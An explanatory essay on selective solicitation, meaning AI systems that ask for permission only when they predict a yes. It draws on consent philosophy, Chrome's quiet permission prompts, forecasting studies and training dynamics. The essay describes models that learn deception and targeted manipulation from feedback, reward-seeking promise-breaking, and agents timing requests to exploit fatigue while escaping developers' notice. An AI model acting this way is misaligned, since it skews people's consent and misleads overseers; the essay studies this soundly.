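# Selective solicitation: asking for permission only when a yes is predicted

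## What consent does and what a forecast of the answer changes

Selective solicitation is the practice of asking for permission only at the times, of the people and in the words that the asker predicts will get a yes. It matters for AI because a system that works on people's behalf often needs permission before it acts, and may be able to forecast who will give it. A system that solicits selectively never acts without a yes and puts no pressure on anyone, but it stays silent when it expects a no. People do this too, as when an employee waits until the manager is in a good mood before asking for a day off. But a person can do it with only a few acquaintances, whereas a system with a record of past answers could do it with an entire workforce. The subject draws on the philosophy of consent and on AI safety, and is closely related to research in behavioural economics on how the setting of a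 choice affects what people choose.

### What a yes does

Consent changes what other people may do. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a car. The traveller has a duty not to take it, which the owner's yes removes. Taking the car could still be wrong for another reason, perhaps because the owner's family badly needs it that week, but it would no longer violate the owner's right. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, adds two cases. In one, a host gives a visitor an ornament the visitor has admired. In the other, a patient with a disabling illness books a risky operation and signs the form. Their consent permits the visitor to take the ornament home and the surgeon to operate, acts that would otherwise be theft and assault.

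Philosophers call consent *valid* when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person. Someone can say yes without giving valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual conditions from medical ethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, have enough information and agree voluntarily. Ireland's health service, the HSE, lists much the same conditions and adds that patients must understand that they can refuse, or agree now and withdraw later.

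Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know to give consent. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that the person needs to know only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party proposes to do. A patient who agrees to a blood draw does not need to understand the biology. But if the patient thinks the doctor is an amateur artist who plans to sketch some blood, the patient's yes permits nothing, because the patient and doctor do not share an understanding of which right the patient is giving up. On this account, the patient does not need to know why the doctor chose this patient or that time.

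A valid yes also covers only the person and the act it was given for. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets a guest into her home has not given anyone else permission to enter, nor has she agreed to let the guest kiss her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which patients refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would later be glad of. The case is awkward for anyone who defends consent purely as a way to protect patients' welfare, because the prediction then seems to make asking redundant. Defenders of the consent requirement therefore also appeal to other grounds, such as autonomy and ownership of one's own body, which give a reason to ask even when the answer looks certain. Selective solicitation meets the requirement in a strict sense, because the system uses the forecast to decide whether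 to ask and still leaves the answer to the person.

### Permission as a limit on what AI systems do

AI-safety researchers have a practical reason to care about consent. Nobody has written down everything people value in a form that a powerful system could follow, but a rule that forbids certain intrusions unless the affected person agrees requires specifying much less.

One version of this idea is called boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gathers the main writings on it, chiefly those of Andrew Critch and of David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad. Critch uses "boundary" to mean the approximate causal separation of one region from another, as with a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a computer firewall. The formal version uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate an inside from an outside, so that someone who knows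 the state of the blanket can't predict the inside any better by learning about the outside. Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences, so a system could respect a person's boundary without first working out what the person wants. Davidad hopes that a list of violations, each intelligible to humans, would be enough for basic safety, meaning that humanity would very probably survive a system that kept every violation on the list near zero.

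Read strictly, such a rule forbids too much. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad points out that a person may consent to surgery to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector would block the surgeon's blade unless the patient had some protocol for letting it through. Consent is the obvious candidate, but it is a less complete solution than it looks. In the discussion beneath the compilation, one reader offered surgery as a counterexample to the whole approach. The reply was that surgery on a consenting patient involves no conflict, but that in many other cases consent does not cancel the violation.

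Critch also says that an AI system should respect a boundary around a human's ability to decide independently whether to correct it, and should not reduce the person's autonomy by meddling with their perceptions or thoughts. This boundary matters more here than skin, because a request for permission directly affects a person's perceptions and thoughts. Yet one polite question at a well-chosen hour is hard to describe as meddling, and a formal boundary that ruled it out would probably rule out most conversation. The boundary approach, as it stands, therefore gives little ground for objecting to selective solicitation.

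In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) describes a photo-sharing agent that needs consent from both its user, Alice, and her friends before it posts a picture of them together. Most of Singh's criteria for consent, such as attention and freedom from coercion, concern the person who answers, but the asker also must not mislead that person or hold them in subjugation. Singh also observes that most writing on consent is about judging past actions, as a court does when it decides whether someone committed a violation, whereas an agent has to decide beforehand when to obtain consent.

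Designers have not settled when an agent should ask for permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single instruction can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services, so asking at every step is impractical. The agent could instead learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, but the paper treats the right threshold for asking as an open question. Such an agent acts without asking when it is confident of approval and asks when in doubt, whereas a selective solicitor asks when it is confident and neither asks nor acts when in doubt.

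### Kumar's problem

Ramana Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control. The stronger party can manipulate any sign it uses to read those wishes, even inadvertently. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel, say and do in different settings. The babysitter can ask what the child wants, but has already fixed the answer by arranging the room or just choosing a tone of voice. Kumar doubts that the child then has any meaningful way to choose.

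Kumar counts the ability to predict as a form of power, alongside brute force, allies and private information, and argues that a difficult central part of the problem remains even when the stronger party means well. For example, an affectionate babysitter still has to choose how to present the options. Kumar does not work out a solution in the post, but suggests reducing the inequality itself and making decisions jointly. Kumar also warns against treating consent as a single round of questions followed by an action, because people need room to change their minds and seek recourse.

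It is not clear how much of this carries over to a system that solicits selectively. Such a system has less power than the babysitter because it waits for circumstances to arise instead of arranging them. But if the babysitter had waited for the right setting instead of creating it, the child's yes would be hardly better evidence of what the child wants. This is less of a worry if the child would have said yes in every setting, because then the babysitter's knowledge made no difference to the answer.

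### The rule, and an office with 1,000 employees

A selective solicitor estimates the probability *p(i, t, w)* that person *i* would say yes if asked at time *t* with wording *w*. This estimate is the *assent forecast*. The system asks only when the forecast is above a number θ, the *asking threshold*, and acts only if the person says yes, so a forecast that is too high leads only to a refusal.

For example, an AI office assistant schedules work at a company with 1,000 employees. It could schedule better if it read their mail, but it needs each employee's permission to read that employee's mailbox. It may ask any of the 1,000, and it never reads mail without a yes. A yes covers only scheduling, so an employee who agrees has not agreed to let a manager search the mailbox for complaints. (The people who write to the employee also have a stake, much like the friends in Singh's photograph, but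 the example leaves them aside.) If θ is 0.9 and, at four on Thursday, the assistant forecasts a 0.95 chance of a yes from one employee and a 0.4 chance from a colleague, it sends a request only to the first.

The assistant threatens nobody. Even when there is a threat, whether it invalidates consent depends on more than the amount of pressure. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) describes a struggling club owner who lets a customer into the VIP area to avoid losing $1,000 in profit. The owner's consent is valid if the customer merely threatened to stop coming, but not if the customer threatened to spread false rumours that would cost the same $1,000. The owner acts just as voluntarily in both cases, and the difference is whether the threat was legitimate.

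An employee can also fear a penalty that nobody has threatened. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that such a fear invalidates consent if it causes the yes and the penalty would be illegitimate, even when the asker neither caused the fear nor knows about it. Dougherty admits that this is hard on askers who act in good faith. This matters in an office because employees who suspect that their manager will hear of a refusal are likely to say yes, and a good forecasting system would give them high scores. The example therefore has to stipulate both that refusing carries no penalty and that the employees believe this.

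The assistant also offers no bonus for saying yes; the better schedule is the purpose of the request. Nor does it lie. Bromwich and Millum, in a reply to Dougherty about deception, treat it as common ground that lies can invalidate consent, as when a surgeon talks a patient into an operation by misstating the risks. The assistant asks only once and accepts a no. Someone who gives in to the tenth request may be worn out, and Dougherty lists draining a person's energy among the pressures that need their own account. In this respect the assistant is gentler than a system that asks everyone, since it never contacts most of the people who would refuse.

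### Steady and variable assent

Two employees can have the same forecast of 0.95 even if one's answer is much less settled than the other's. An employee's assent is *steady* if they would say yes at any reasonable time and to any fair wording of the request. It is *variable* if their answer would depend on the occasion or the wording. Ana has thought about mailbox access and is happy with it. Ben would refuse on most days, but he would agree late on Thursday, when he has a backlog and the message mentions it. At four on Thursday, the assistant may forecast 0.95 for both, although Ben would refuse at most other times.

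Steadiness is a property of the employee, but the forecast also depends on how much the assistant knows. A new recruit with firm views might get a forecast of 0.5 only because the assistant has no record to go on. Telling Ana from Ben requires checking how a well-founded forecast changes with *t* and *w*, because a log with one request and one answer for each looks the same for both.

The mix of employees can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 employees would agree in any of the ten half-days of a working week, 500 would never agree, and 300 would agree in only one of the ten. An assistant that asks every employee once, at a random half-day, can expect 230 yeses, from the 200 who would always agree plus a tenth of the 300. An assistant with perfect forecasts sends 500 requests and gets 500 yeses. The extra 270 all come from people who would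 have refused in nine of the ten half-days.

Ben's yes may still have worth, because people change their minds for good reasons and what he wants at one hour of the week is not necessarily closer to what he really wants than what he wants at another. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, discusses a woman on a canyon swing who had told her boyfriend to push her if she could not jump. At the edge she said repeatedly that she did not want him to, and he pushed her anyway. Sun argues that he wronged her, because her refusal at the edge revoked the earlier yes, however frightened she was. The argument concerns consent over one's body, and Sun accepts that a gift of property can be irrevocable. But access to a mailbox is ongoing, so it is more like letting someone stay in the house than giving away an ornament, and there is a fair case that Ben should be able to end it whenever he likes.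 Still, a right to withdraw helps people who speak up, and the assistant does not ask Ben on Friday, when he would say no.

This leaves two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether any single consent is defective, for example whether Ben's yes fails to permit the reading of his mail. He is a competent adult who knew what the assistant proposed and could have refused without penalty. Nobody threatened him or lied to him, but that does not settle the question. Pettigrew argues that consent can be less than fully effective when it rests on preferences that unjust social pressure produced, even if the person sincerely holds them, so the history behind a yes can matter. The second question is whether the pattern of asking is wrong even if every consent in it is sound. With the numbers above, the assistant can truthfully report 500 requests and 500 agreements. A manager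 who reads that report will probably conclude that the staff welcome the arrangement, when half of them would never accept it and most of the rest would usually turn it down.

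## How a system predicts a yes and decides whether to ask

The assistant that got 500 yeses from 500 requests had perfect forecasts. No real system has those, but Google's widely used Chrome browser does estimate whether a user will refuse a website's request for permission. If a refusal looks nearly certain, Chrome displays the request less conspicuously. Google's engineers have published two large studies of this practice, and their figures show both what such forecasts can do and how easy it is to overrate them.

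### Chrome's quiet prompts

A website needs the user's permission to send notifications or read the device's location. When the site asks, the browser normally shows a box with buttons to allow or block the request. Users turn down most of these requests. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) found in *“Shhh...be quiet!”* that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts concerned notifications. Users granted only 10% of those prompts on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

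Google therefore added a "quiet" prompt. In the desktop version that Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) studied in *Don't Interrupt Me*, a small label reading "Notifications blocked" appears at the left of the address bar and then shrinks to an icon. The site gets no permission unless the user clicks the label and chooses to allow it. Another version, the "quietest" prompt, shows only the icon.

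At first Chrome chose between prompts by simple rules. It showed a quieter prompt for requests from sites with unusually high denial rates, and for every request to a user who had denied three in a row within 28 days. Bilogrevic and colleagues tested these rules for ten days in March 2020 on more than 40 million users, half of whom saw only ordinary prompts. With the rules, the average Android user's denial rate fell from 56.1% to 38.5% and the grant rate from 20.1% to 19.1%. On desktop, denials fell from 14.5% to 11.5% and grants from 10% to 9.8%. Many Android users who would have pressed "block" ignored the quiet prompt instead.

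However, the list of sites covered only 1–3% of notification requests, and the rule about three denials applied to only 14% of desktop users. Google later replaced the denial rule with a neural network that predicts the user's answer. Its inputs are the type of permission, whether the device is a computer or a phone, whether the user clicked or pressed a key just before the request, and the user's record over the past 28 days. The record consists of the number of ordinary prompts the user saw and the fractions they granted, denied, dismissed (closed without choosing) and ignored. It excludes quiet prompts.

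The engineers set the model a precision target of at least 95% to limit how many yeses a site could lose. At that precision, users would have granted at most five of every 100 quieted requests if Chrome had shown ordinary prompts for them.

Chrome applies its rules in a fixed order. If the site is among those with the lowest grant rates, the user gets the quietest prompt. Otherwise, if the user has asked for quieter messages in the settings, they get a quiet prompt. If neither rule applies, Chrome runs the model, but only for users who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days. If the model predicts that a grant is very unlikely, Chrome shows the quiet prompt. In all other cases it shows the ordinary one.

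Harbach and colleagues evaluated the model on more than 20 million desktop prompts from June 2023. They calculated precision and recall afterwards, from how users responded to whichever prompt Chrome had shown them. Precision is the share of quieted requests that users did not grant, and recall is the share of all ungranted requests that Chrome quieted.

| | Notifications | Location |
|---|---|---|
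| Share of requests that the model decided | 43% | 24% |
| Share of those that Chrome quieted | 96% | 81% |
| Post-hoc precision | 99% | 99% |
| Post-hoc recall | 96% | 83% |

They also surveyed about 13,100 users just after Chrome had quieted a request, and 51% had not noticed the prompt. About half the sample answered questions about the practice. Of those, 84% found it at least moderately helpful, and 10% were very or extremely uneasy about it. People who explained their unease most often said they wanted more control.

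Chromium's *Permissions Prediction Service* describes a larger system, in which a model on Google's servers now also considers the address of the requesting site. Other models on the user's device can score how relevant the request is to the page's content, using a snapshot of the page and, in some versions, its text. The device sends Google the score but not the page. These additions apply only to users who have agreed to share the addresses they visit. Other users get a simpler model that runs entirely on the device. Chrome still shows a quiet prompt only when the model rates a grant "very unlikely", and it shows the ordinary prompt if the final prediction fails.

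People who deny almost every request elsewhere often do want notifications from, say, a messaging site. Harbach and colleagues noticed that a model that knows only people's past answers will miss this, and adding the site's address should help. Google is also making the prediction less important on phones. Agarwal and Sartori (2026), in *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, announced that from version 155 Chrome on Android will move to a notification prompt that does not block the page and expires if ignored. A user who misses it can subscribe later from the site's settings.

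### What the accuracy figures measure

Most of the 99% precision comes from factors other than the model's skill at prediction, including that people refuse most notification requests anyway. On desktop, a program that predicted "no" every time would have been right about 90% of the time in 2020. The recall figure is even less informative. Chrome quieted 96% of the notification requests that its model decided, and quieting 96% of them at random would also have caught about 96% of the refusals. For location requests, random quieting would have given a recall of about 81%, compared with the model's 83%.

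The other source is the quiet prompt itself, which makes a grant less likely. In September 2019, Bilogrevic and colleagues tried several quiet designs on randomly chosen users of Chrome's test version, without predicting how they would respond. Grants fell by between 79% and 98%, depending on the design. Suppose users would grant 10 out of 100 ordinary prompts. A fall of 79% leaves about two, so a browser that quieted every request could report a precision of 98% without predicting anything. The label Chrome now uses is probably easier to notice than the icons in that test, so its effect may be smaller. But Harbach and colleagues accept that the quiet prompt's low visibility helps explain why the measured precision was 99% when they had aimed for 95%.

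The target of 95% is a better guide to the model's skill, because it refers to how people respond to ordinary prompts. There is also some indirect evidence that even the crude early rule, which applied to people who had denied three requests in a row, picked out people who were unlikely to grant the next. If the 14% of desktop users it applied to had been typical, a 79% fall in their grants would have taken the average grant rate from 10% to about 8.9%, but the rate fell only to 9.8%. This calculation is rough because it combines two different groups of users.

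In the survey, 25% of respondents said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to want to allow the site's request, yet users granted only about 1% of quieted requests. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's stated intentions may differ from their behaviour, as they often do with privacy. But only 40% of respondents could pick a useful first step for overriding the block. Some predictions of a refusal that were counted as correct therefore probably involved users who would have said yes to a request they could see.

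The same problem is worse for a selective solicitor. A user may overlook a quiet prompt, but an employee whom the office assistant never asks has no chance to say yes. The assistant can correct itself after a refusal shows that it wrongly predicted a yes, but it never discovers a wrongly predicted no because it doesn't ask.

Chrome has two safeguards against this. It ignores the model's prediction on a fraction of requests, so even a user for whom the model would quiet every prompt still sees ordinary ones 15–30% of the time. Quiet prompts also don't count towards the minimum of four, so Chrome stops applying the model to a user who has seen hardly any ordinary prompts for 28 days, and that user starts to see them again. A selective solicitor could check its forecasts in the same way, by sometimes asking people it expects to refuse, though it would then no longer be asking only when it predicts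 a yes.

The browser filters requests for the person who has to answer them, and the website that wants the permission has no control over the filter. In selective solicitation, the asker does the filtering for its own benefit. Both the browser's forecast and the office assistant's spare people interruptions, but the browser's puts the sites at some disadvantage, while the office assistant's also raises the assistant's rate of success.

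Chrome's rules may encourage websites to become selective. Under the 2021 rules, a site went on the list if users denied more than 49% of the requests they explicitly answered and its denial rate was among the worst 5%. After that, 70% of its visitors saw the quiet prompt until its record improved. Google wanted sites to ask in context and offer notifications worth having, but a site could also improve its record by asking only visitors who looked likely to agree.

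### Forecasting one person's answer

Unlike Chrome's model, which only has to recognise a likely no, the office assistant has to recognise a likely yes. The closest test of this is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 205 participants imagined training a personal assistant and said which data it could share with which tools. The researchers then used a language model and similar participants' answers to predict decisions the model had not seen. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time in the quarter of cases where the model was most confident.

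Participants said yes to 69% of the requests in the data, so always predicting yes would have been that accurate. The model did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when given only a participant's demographics and attitudes. With the participant's decisions from one to four earlier scenarios, it reached 77.7%. Of its predicted yeses, 92.8% were correct, which is the most important figure for selective solicitation. A system that asked only when it predicted a yes would cut refusals from about 31 in every 100 requests to about 7, but would miss roughly 15% of the people who would have agreed.

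Wu and colleagues instead wanted their assistant to share data without asking whenever it was confident of approval, so its prediction would replace the person's yes. Their results also come from hypothetical requests, and they kept only answers of "always share" or "never share", which leaves out people whose answers were less settled. Even so, some participants were hard to predict. The model was right only 49% of the time for one participant who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life.

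Researchers have studied predicting opinions more than predicting permissions. They often use *digital twins*, which are language models that receive one person's past answers and answer new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 71.7% accuracy for twins with more than 500 answers per person. That is about 87.7% of the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers, which implies a repeat rate of about 82%. Some of the twins' errors may therefore reflect people who would answer differently on another day.

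It is not clear how much personal detail adds. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with full personal histories were 74.8% accurate, compared with 62.9% for random guessing, but they were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favourable result for twins built from interviews and surveys. They scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the person's own consistency, compared with 0.74 for twins given only demographics. But their score fell to 0.66 in economic games, where participants make choices instead of reporting opinions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points to weak correlations between twins and the people they imitate, and concludes that more personal context is not enough by itself.

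Predicting whether someone will change their mind is harder still. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and the typical error was about 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the models did only a little better than guessing the average change for everyone. Profiles of the participants' personality and background helped one model noticeably and the other three hardly at all.

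Most of these results come from models that were already old by late 2026, such as o3-mini and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. More seriously, these studies mostly compare different people or different questions, and none forecasts how one person's answer to the same request would change between Thursday afternoon and Friday morning. So there is fair evidence that a system can find people like Ana, who would agree at any time, if it has a record of their decisions, but much less evidence that it could pick the hour at which Ben would agree.

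### The asking threshold

How confident a system should be before it asks depends on what it gains from a yes and loses from a no. Suppose that a yes earns *g*, a refusal costs *r* and silence earns nothing. If the forecast is *p*, a request earns on average

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *r*/(*g* + *r*), so that fraction is the asking threshold θ. If the system gains 1 from a yes and loses 4 from a refusal, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. On average, it would gain 0.75 by asking an employee with a forecast of 0.95 and lose 2 by asking a colleague with a forecast of 0.4, so only the first is worth asking. The office assistant's threshold of 0.9 would be right for a system that loses nine times as much from a refusal as it gains from a yes.

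If refusals carry no penalty, the threshold is zero. The system then asks everyone who might agree, and it has every reason to ask again after a no. Someone like Ben, who would agree in one half-day out of ten, would probably refuse a single request made at a random time. But if each request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 requests would give the system a 90% chance of at least one yes. Penalizing refusals is the obvious way to stop this pestering, and it also makes the system selective.

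Removing the penalty for refusals would not entirely remove the selection either, because every request takes up some of the person's attention, whatever the answer. If the system counts this as a loss of *c*, the threshold becomes (*r* + *c*)/(*g* + *r*), or *c*/*g* without the penalty. A system that gains 1 from a yes and loses 0.2 for each interruption would therefore still pass over anyone whose predicted chance of saying yes is below 0.2. So a system that holds back to spare people's attention may behave much like one that holds back to avoid refusals, although its threshold will usually be lower.

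The formula counts a refusal only as a loss, so it leaves out the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the question is answered first. It also leaves out why the predicted chance of a yes is high, so it gives the assistant as much reason to ask Ben on Thursday afternoon as to ask Ana.

### How training could produce selective asking

A system can learn this threshold from the rewards used to train it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its Tab model this way. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, a penalty of 0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion. The formula above then gives a threshold of 25%, so a model that maximises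 this reward will make a suggestion only if it predicts at least that chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the reduction came from suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The engineers did not build a separate forecaster for this model. They presume that it learned to estimate the chance of acceptance internally because this earned more reward.

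Cursor wanted its model to be selective, but a system that asks for permission could become selective without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains an office assistant on users' ratings, and users tend to give lower ratings just after refusing a request because the request annoyed them. Those lower ratings act as *r*. The assistant would get higher ratings by learning which employees refuse, at which hours and after which wordings, and not asking in those cases. The developer might think of this as training the assistant to be less annoying, which would be partly correct.

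Training can also change when a system asks questions, against its developers' wishes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a coding agent that learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the instructions. The agent lost reward for bad code but not for code it never wrote, so it could avoid the penalty by asking a question. It would have ended up making far fewer edits if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. These were requests for clarification, not permission, and the agent asked too often instead of too selectively. But the case shows that a small detail of the reward can determine when an agent asks, and that developers may learn of this only by monitoring.

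Training on approval can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and only 2% would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from cues about their character, encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

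That behaviour is far worse than a polite request at a convenient time, and the users were simulated. But the result is still relevant, because the model learned to tell a small group of people apart when their feedback was different, and tests of its average behaviour missed this. The researchers also found that stopping the model from gaining approval in one way could lead it to use a less visible one. In a booking task, the model first learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded. When they filtered such conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking. Not asking people who would refuse would be harder to spot than either of these behaviours.

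A developer could instruct the system to ask everyone on equal terms, but the instruction might not hold after heavy training, given the work of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. For others, the documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave the models a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

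A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The later model's conduct depended much more on what it believed would earn reward, even where its developers wanted something else. This suggests that a model which has learned that refusals lower its score might avoid asking people who are likely to refuse, even when instructed to ask everyone. The result does not show that a finished product would do this, because the training run included no safety training and keeping a promise is different from asking for permission.

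There is no known documented case of an AI agent timing its permission requests by predicting the answers. The closest is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers who have chosen to use it. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exist, because an agent that had learned to do this would look, in its developer's records, like one whose requests people almost always accept.

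## Choosing the moment to ask

An asker that can wait has many chances to ask the same person. It needs only one day when the person would say yes, and the person never learns about the days it chose not to ask. A simple model shows how much the asker gains by waiting and how much that gain depends on the forecast.

### One request in 30 days

Suppose the office assistant wants access to the mailbox of Carla, an employee whose willingness to agree changes from day to day. Her willingness is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and she says yes if it is above zero when the assistant asks. Zero is one standard deviation above the mean, so a request on a random day succeeds about 16% of the time.

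Now suppose that the assistant can wait up to 30 days, that its forecast is perfect, and that Carla's willingness on each day is independent of the other days. She has a 0.841 chance of refusing on any given day, so the chance that she would refuse on all 30 is 0.841³⁰, or about 0.006. The assistant therefore has a 99% chance of finding a day when she would agree, and it asks her only on that day.

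An assistant that asked Carla every day until she agreed would have the same 99% chance of success within the 30 days. She would refuse about five times, on average, before agreeing, and she could complain of being pestered. The assistant with the perfect forecast gets the same yes by asking once, so a single polite request can be the result of a long search for a day when she would give in.

Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose the daily forecast *s*, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of 0.5 with Carla's willingness. On a day with forecast *s*, her willingness has a mean of −1 + 0.5*s* and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. The highest of 30 independent forecasts is 2.04 on average, so her mean willingness on the day with the highest forecast is about 0.02. That is just above zero, so a request on that day succeeds about 51% of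 the time. The success rate is 31% for a correlation of 0.25 and 76% for a correlation of 0.75.

Even the weakest of these forecasts nearly doubles the assistant's chances of getting a yes, but it is not known whether a real system could predict one person's changing answers that well.

These figures also assume that the assistant can see all 30 forecasts before it chooses, and that it asks on the best-looking day even if a yes is unlikely. If it asked only when the predicted chance of a yes reached some threshold, it would often not ask at all. With a threshold of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, it would almost never ask Carla, because *s* would have to exceed 4.2, which would happen in fewer than one 30-day period in 2,000. With a correlation of 0.9, it would find a suitable day in about 72% of such periods. A strict threshold therefore protects people like Carla when forecasts are mediocre,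 but protects them less as forecasts improve.

Correlation between days lowers the chance of finding a yes. If Carla's mood changed only once a week, 30 days would contain about four independent moods, and the chance would be 1 − 0.841⁴, or 50%. The assistant could make up for that by waiting longer, but waiting helps much less if her willingness is mostly a settled opinion. The table below still assumes a perfect forecast, but it splits the variance of willingness into a part that stays fixed and a part that changes independently each day. The fixed part differs between employees, so the figures are averages over many people like Carla.

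| Fixed share of the variance | Chance of finding a yes within 30 days | Chance that someone who said yes would agree again on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 16% |
| Half | 71% | 22% |
| 90% | 36% | 44% |
| All | 16% | 100% |

In the top row, the assistant gets a yes from nearly everyone, but few of them would say yes again on another day. In the bottom row, each person's answer is the same every day, so the assistant gains nothing from timing, and anyone who says yes would also say yes on any other day. In this model, the more an asker gains from timing, the less can be inferred from a yes about what the person would say at another time.

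### Approving requests without reading them

Some of the most recent evidence on how much people's answers depend on the moment comes from coding agents, which ask permission many times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval.

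Plans and single actions differ in content as well as timing, so comparing how often users approve them can't show whether people say yes more readily in the middle of a task and think harder at the start. Most of the single requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts, whereas a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change. Rejecting a plan may also be just a way of asking for a better one. Isolating the effect of timing would require showing users the same request at randomly chosen times.

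Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. The testers did not know which part of their behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Among those who saw it early in a session, about 17% refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

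The testers presumably stopped reading the requests as the session went on, rather than becoming more willing to approve dangerous commands. They had nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, part of the fall could come from testers who clicked quickly, and so saw more requests and read less of each.

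An accurate forecast could still lead a system to ask at the wrong time. The chance that a tester would approve the command rose from about 83% early in a session to about 95% after 50 requests. A system with an asking threshold of 90% would hold the command back at first and submit it once the tester was tired. It could do this without any concept of tiredness, using only a record showing that late requests get more approvals.

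Developers report much the same about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some of this may be reasonable, since 57% were more willing to grant permission to a tool they trusted from experience or by reputation. But Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and they advise designers against treating it as a stable preference, which is how an assistant treats it when it trains its forecasts on a log of past approvals.

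### Asking families about organ donation

Hospitals have studied for decades when to ask families about donating a dead relative's organs and who should ask. The usual advice is to keep the request separate from the news of the death, a practice known as decoupling.

Simpkin, Robertson and colleagues (2009), in *Modifiable factors influencing relatives' decision to offer organ donation*, reviewed 20 studies of organ donation requests. In one study, 62% of families consented when staff raised donation before the death and 57% when they raised it afterwards, but only 25% when they raised it while telling the family about the death. Among 285 next of kin interviewed in another study, 68% of those who thought the timing was appropriate had consented, compared with 18% of those who thought it was poor.

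Both comparisons may exaggerate the effect of timing. All 20 studies were observational, so the families asked at different times may have differed in other ways. The interviews also relied on memory, and relatives who did not want to donate may have thought the timing was poor because they did not want to be asked at all.

Later studies are less favourable to decoupling. *Communication with Families Regarding Organ and Tissue Donation after Death* (2018) describes an attempt to apply the advice in nine Australian intensive care units, where specially trained staff were to raise donation in a separate conversation. Families consented in 53% of cases, compared with 56% before the change, although the earlier figure rests on only 25 cases. Within the new programme, families were less likely to consent when the meetings were separate. *Physician Experiences with Communicating Organ Donation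 with the Relatives*, a Dutch study, also found more consent when doctors raised donation in the same conversation as the news that treatment was futile. In Germany, *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* reports similar consent rates whether staff asked before or after the diagnosis of brain death. These results leave only a narrower version of the usual advice, that it is probably a mistake to ask at the same moment as announcing the death.

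A Texas study in the 2009 review compared consent rates for 185 potential donors according to who asked the family. Families consented in 9% of cases when hospital staff asked alone, 67% when a specialist coordinator asked alone and 75% when they asked together. But staff may have called in the coordinator mainly for families who already seemed open to donation, which would explain part of the difference.

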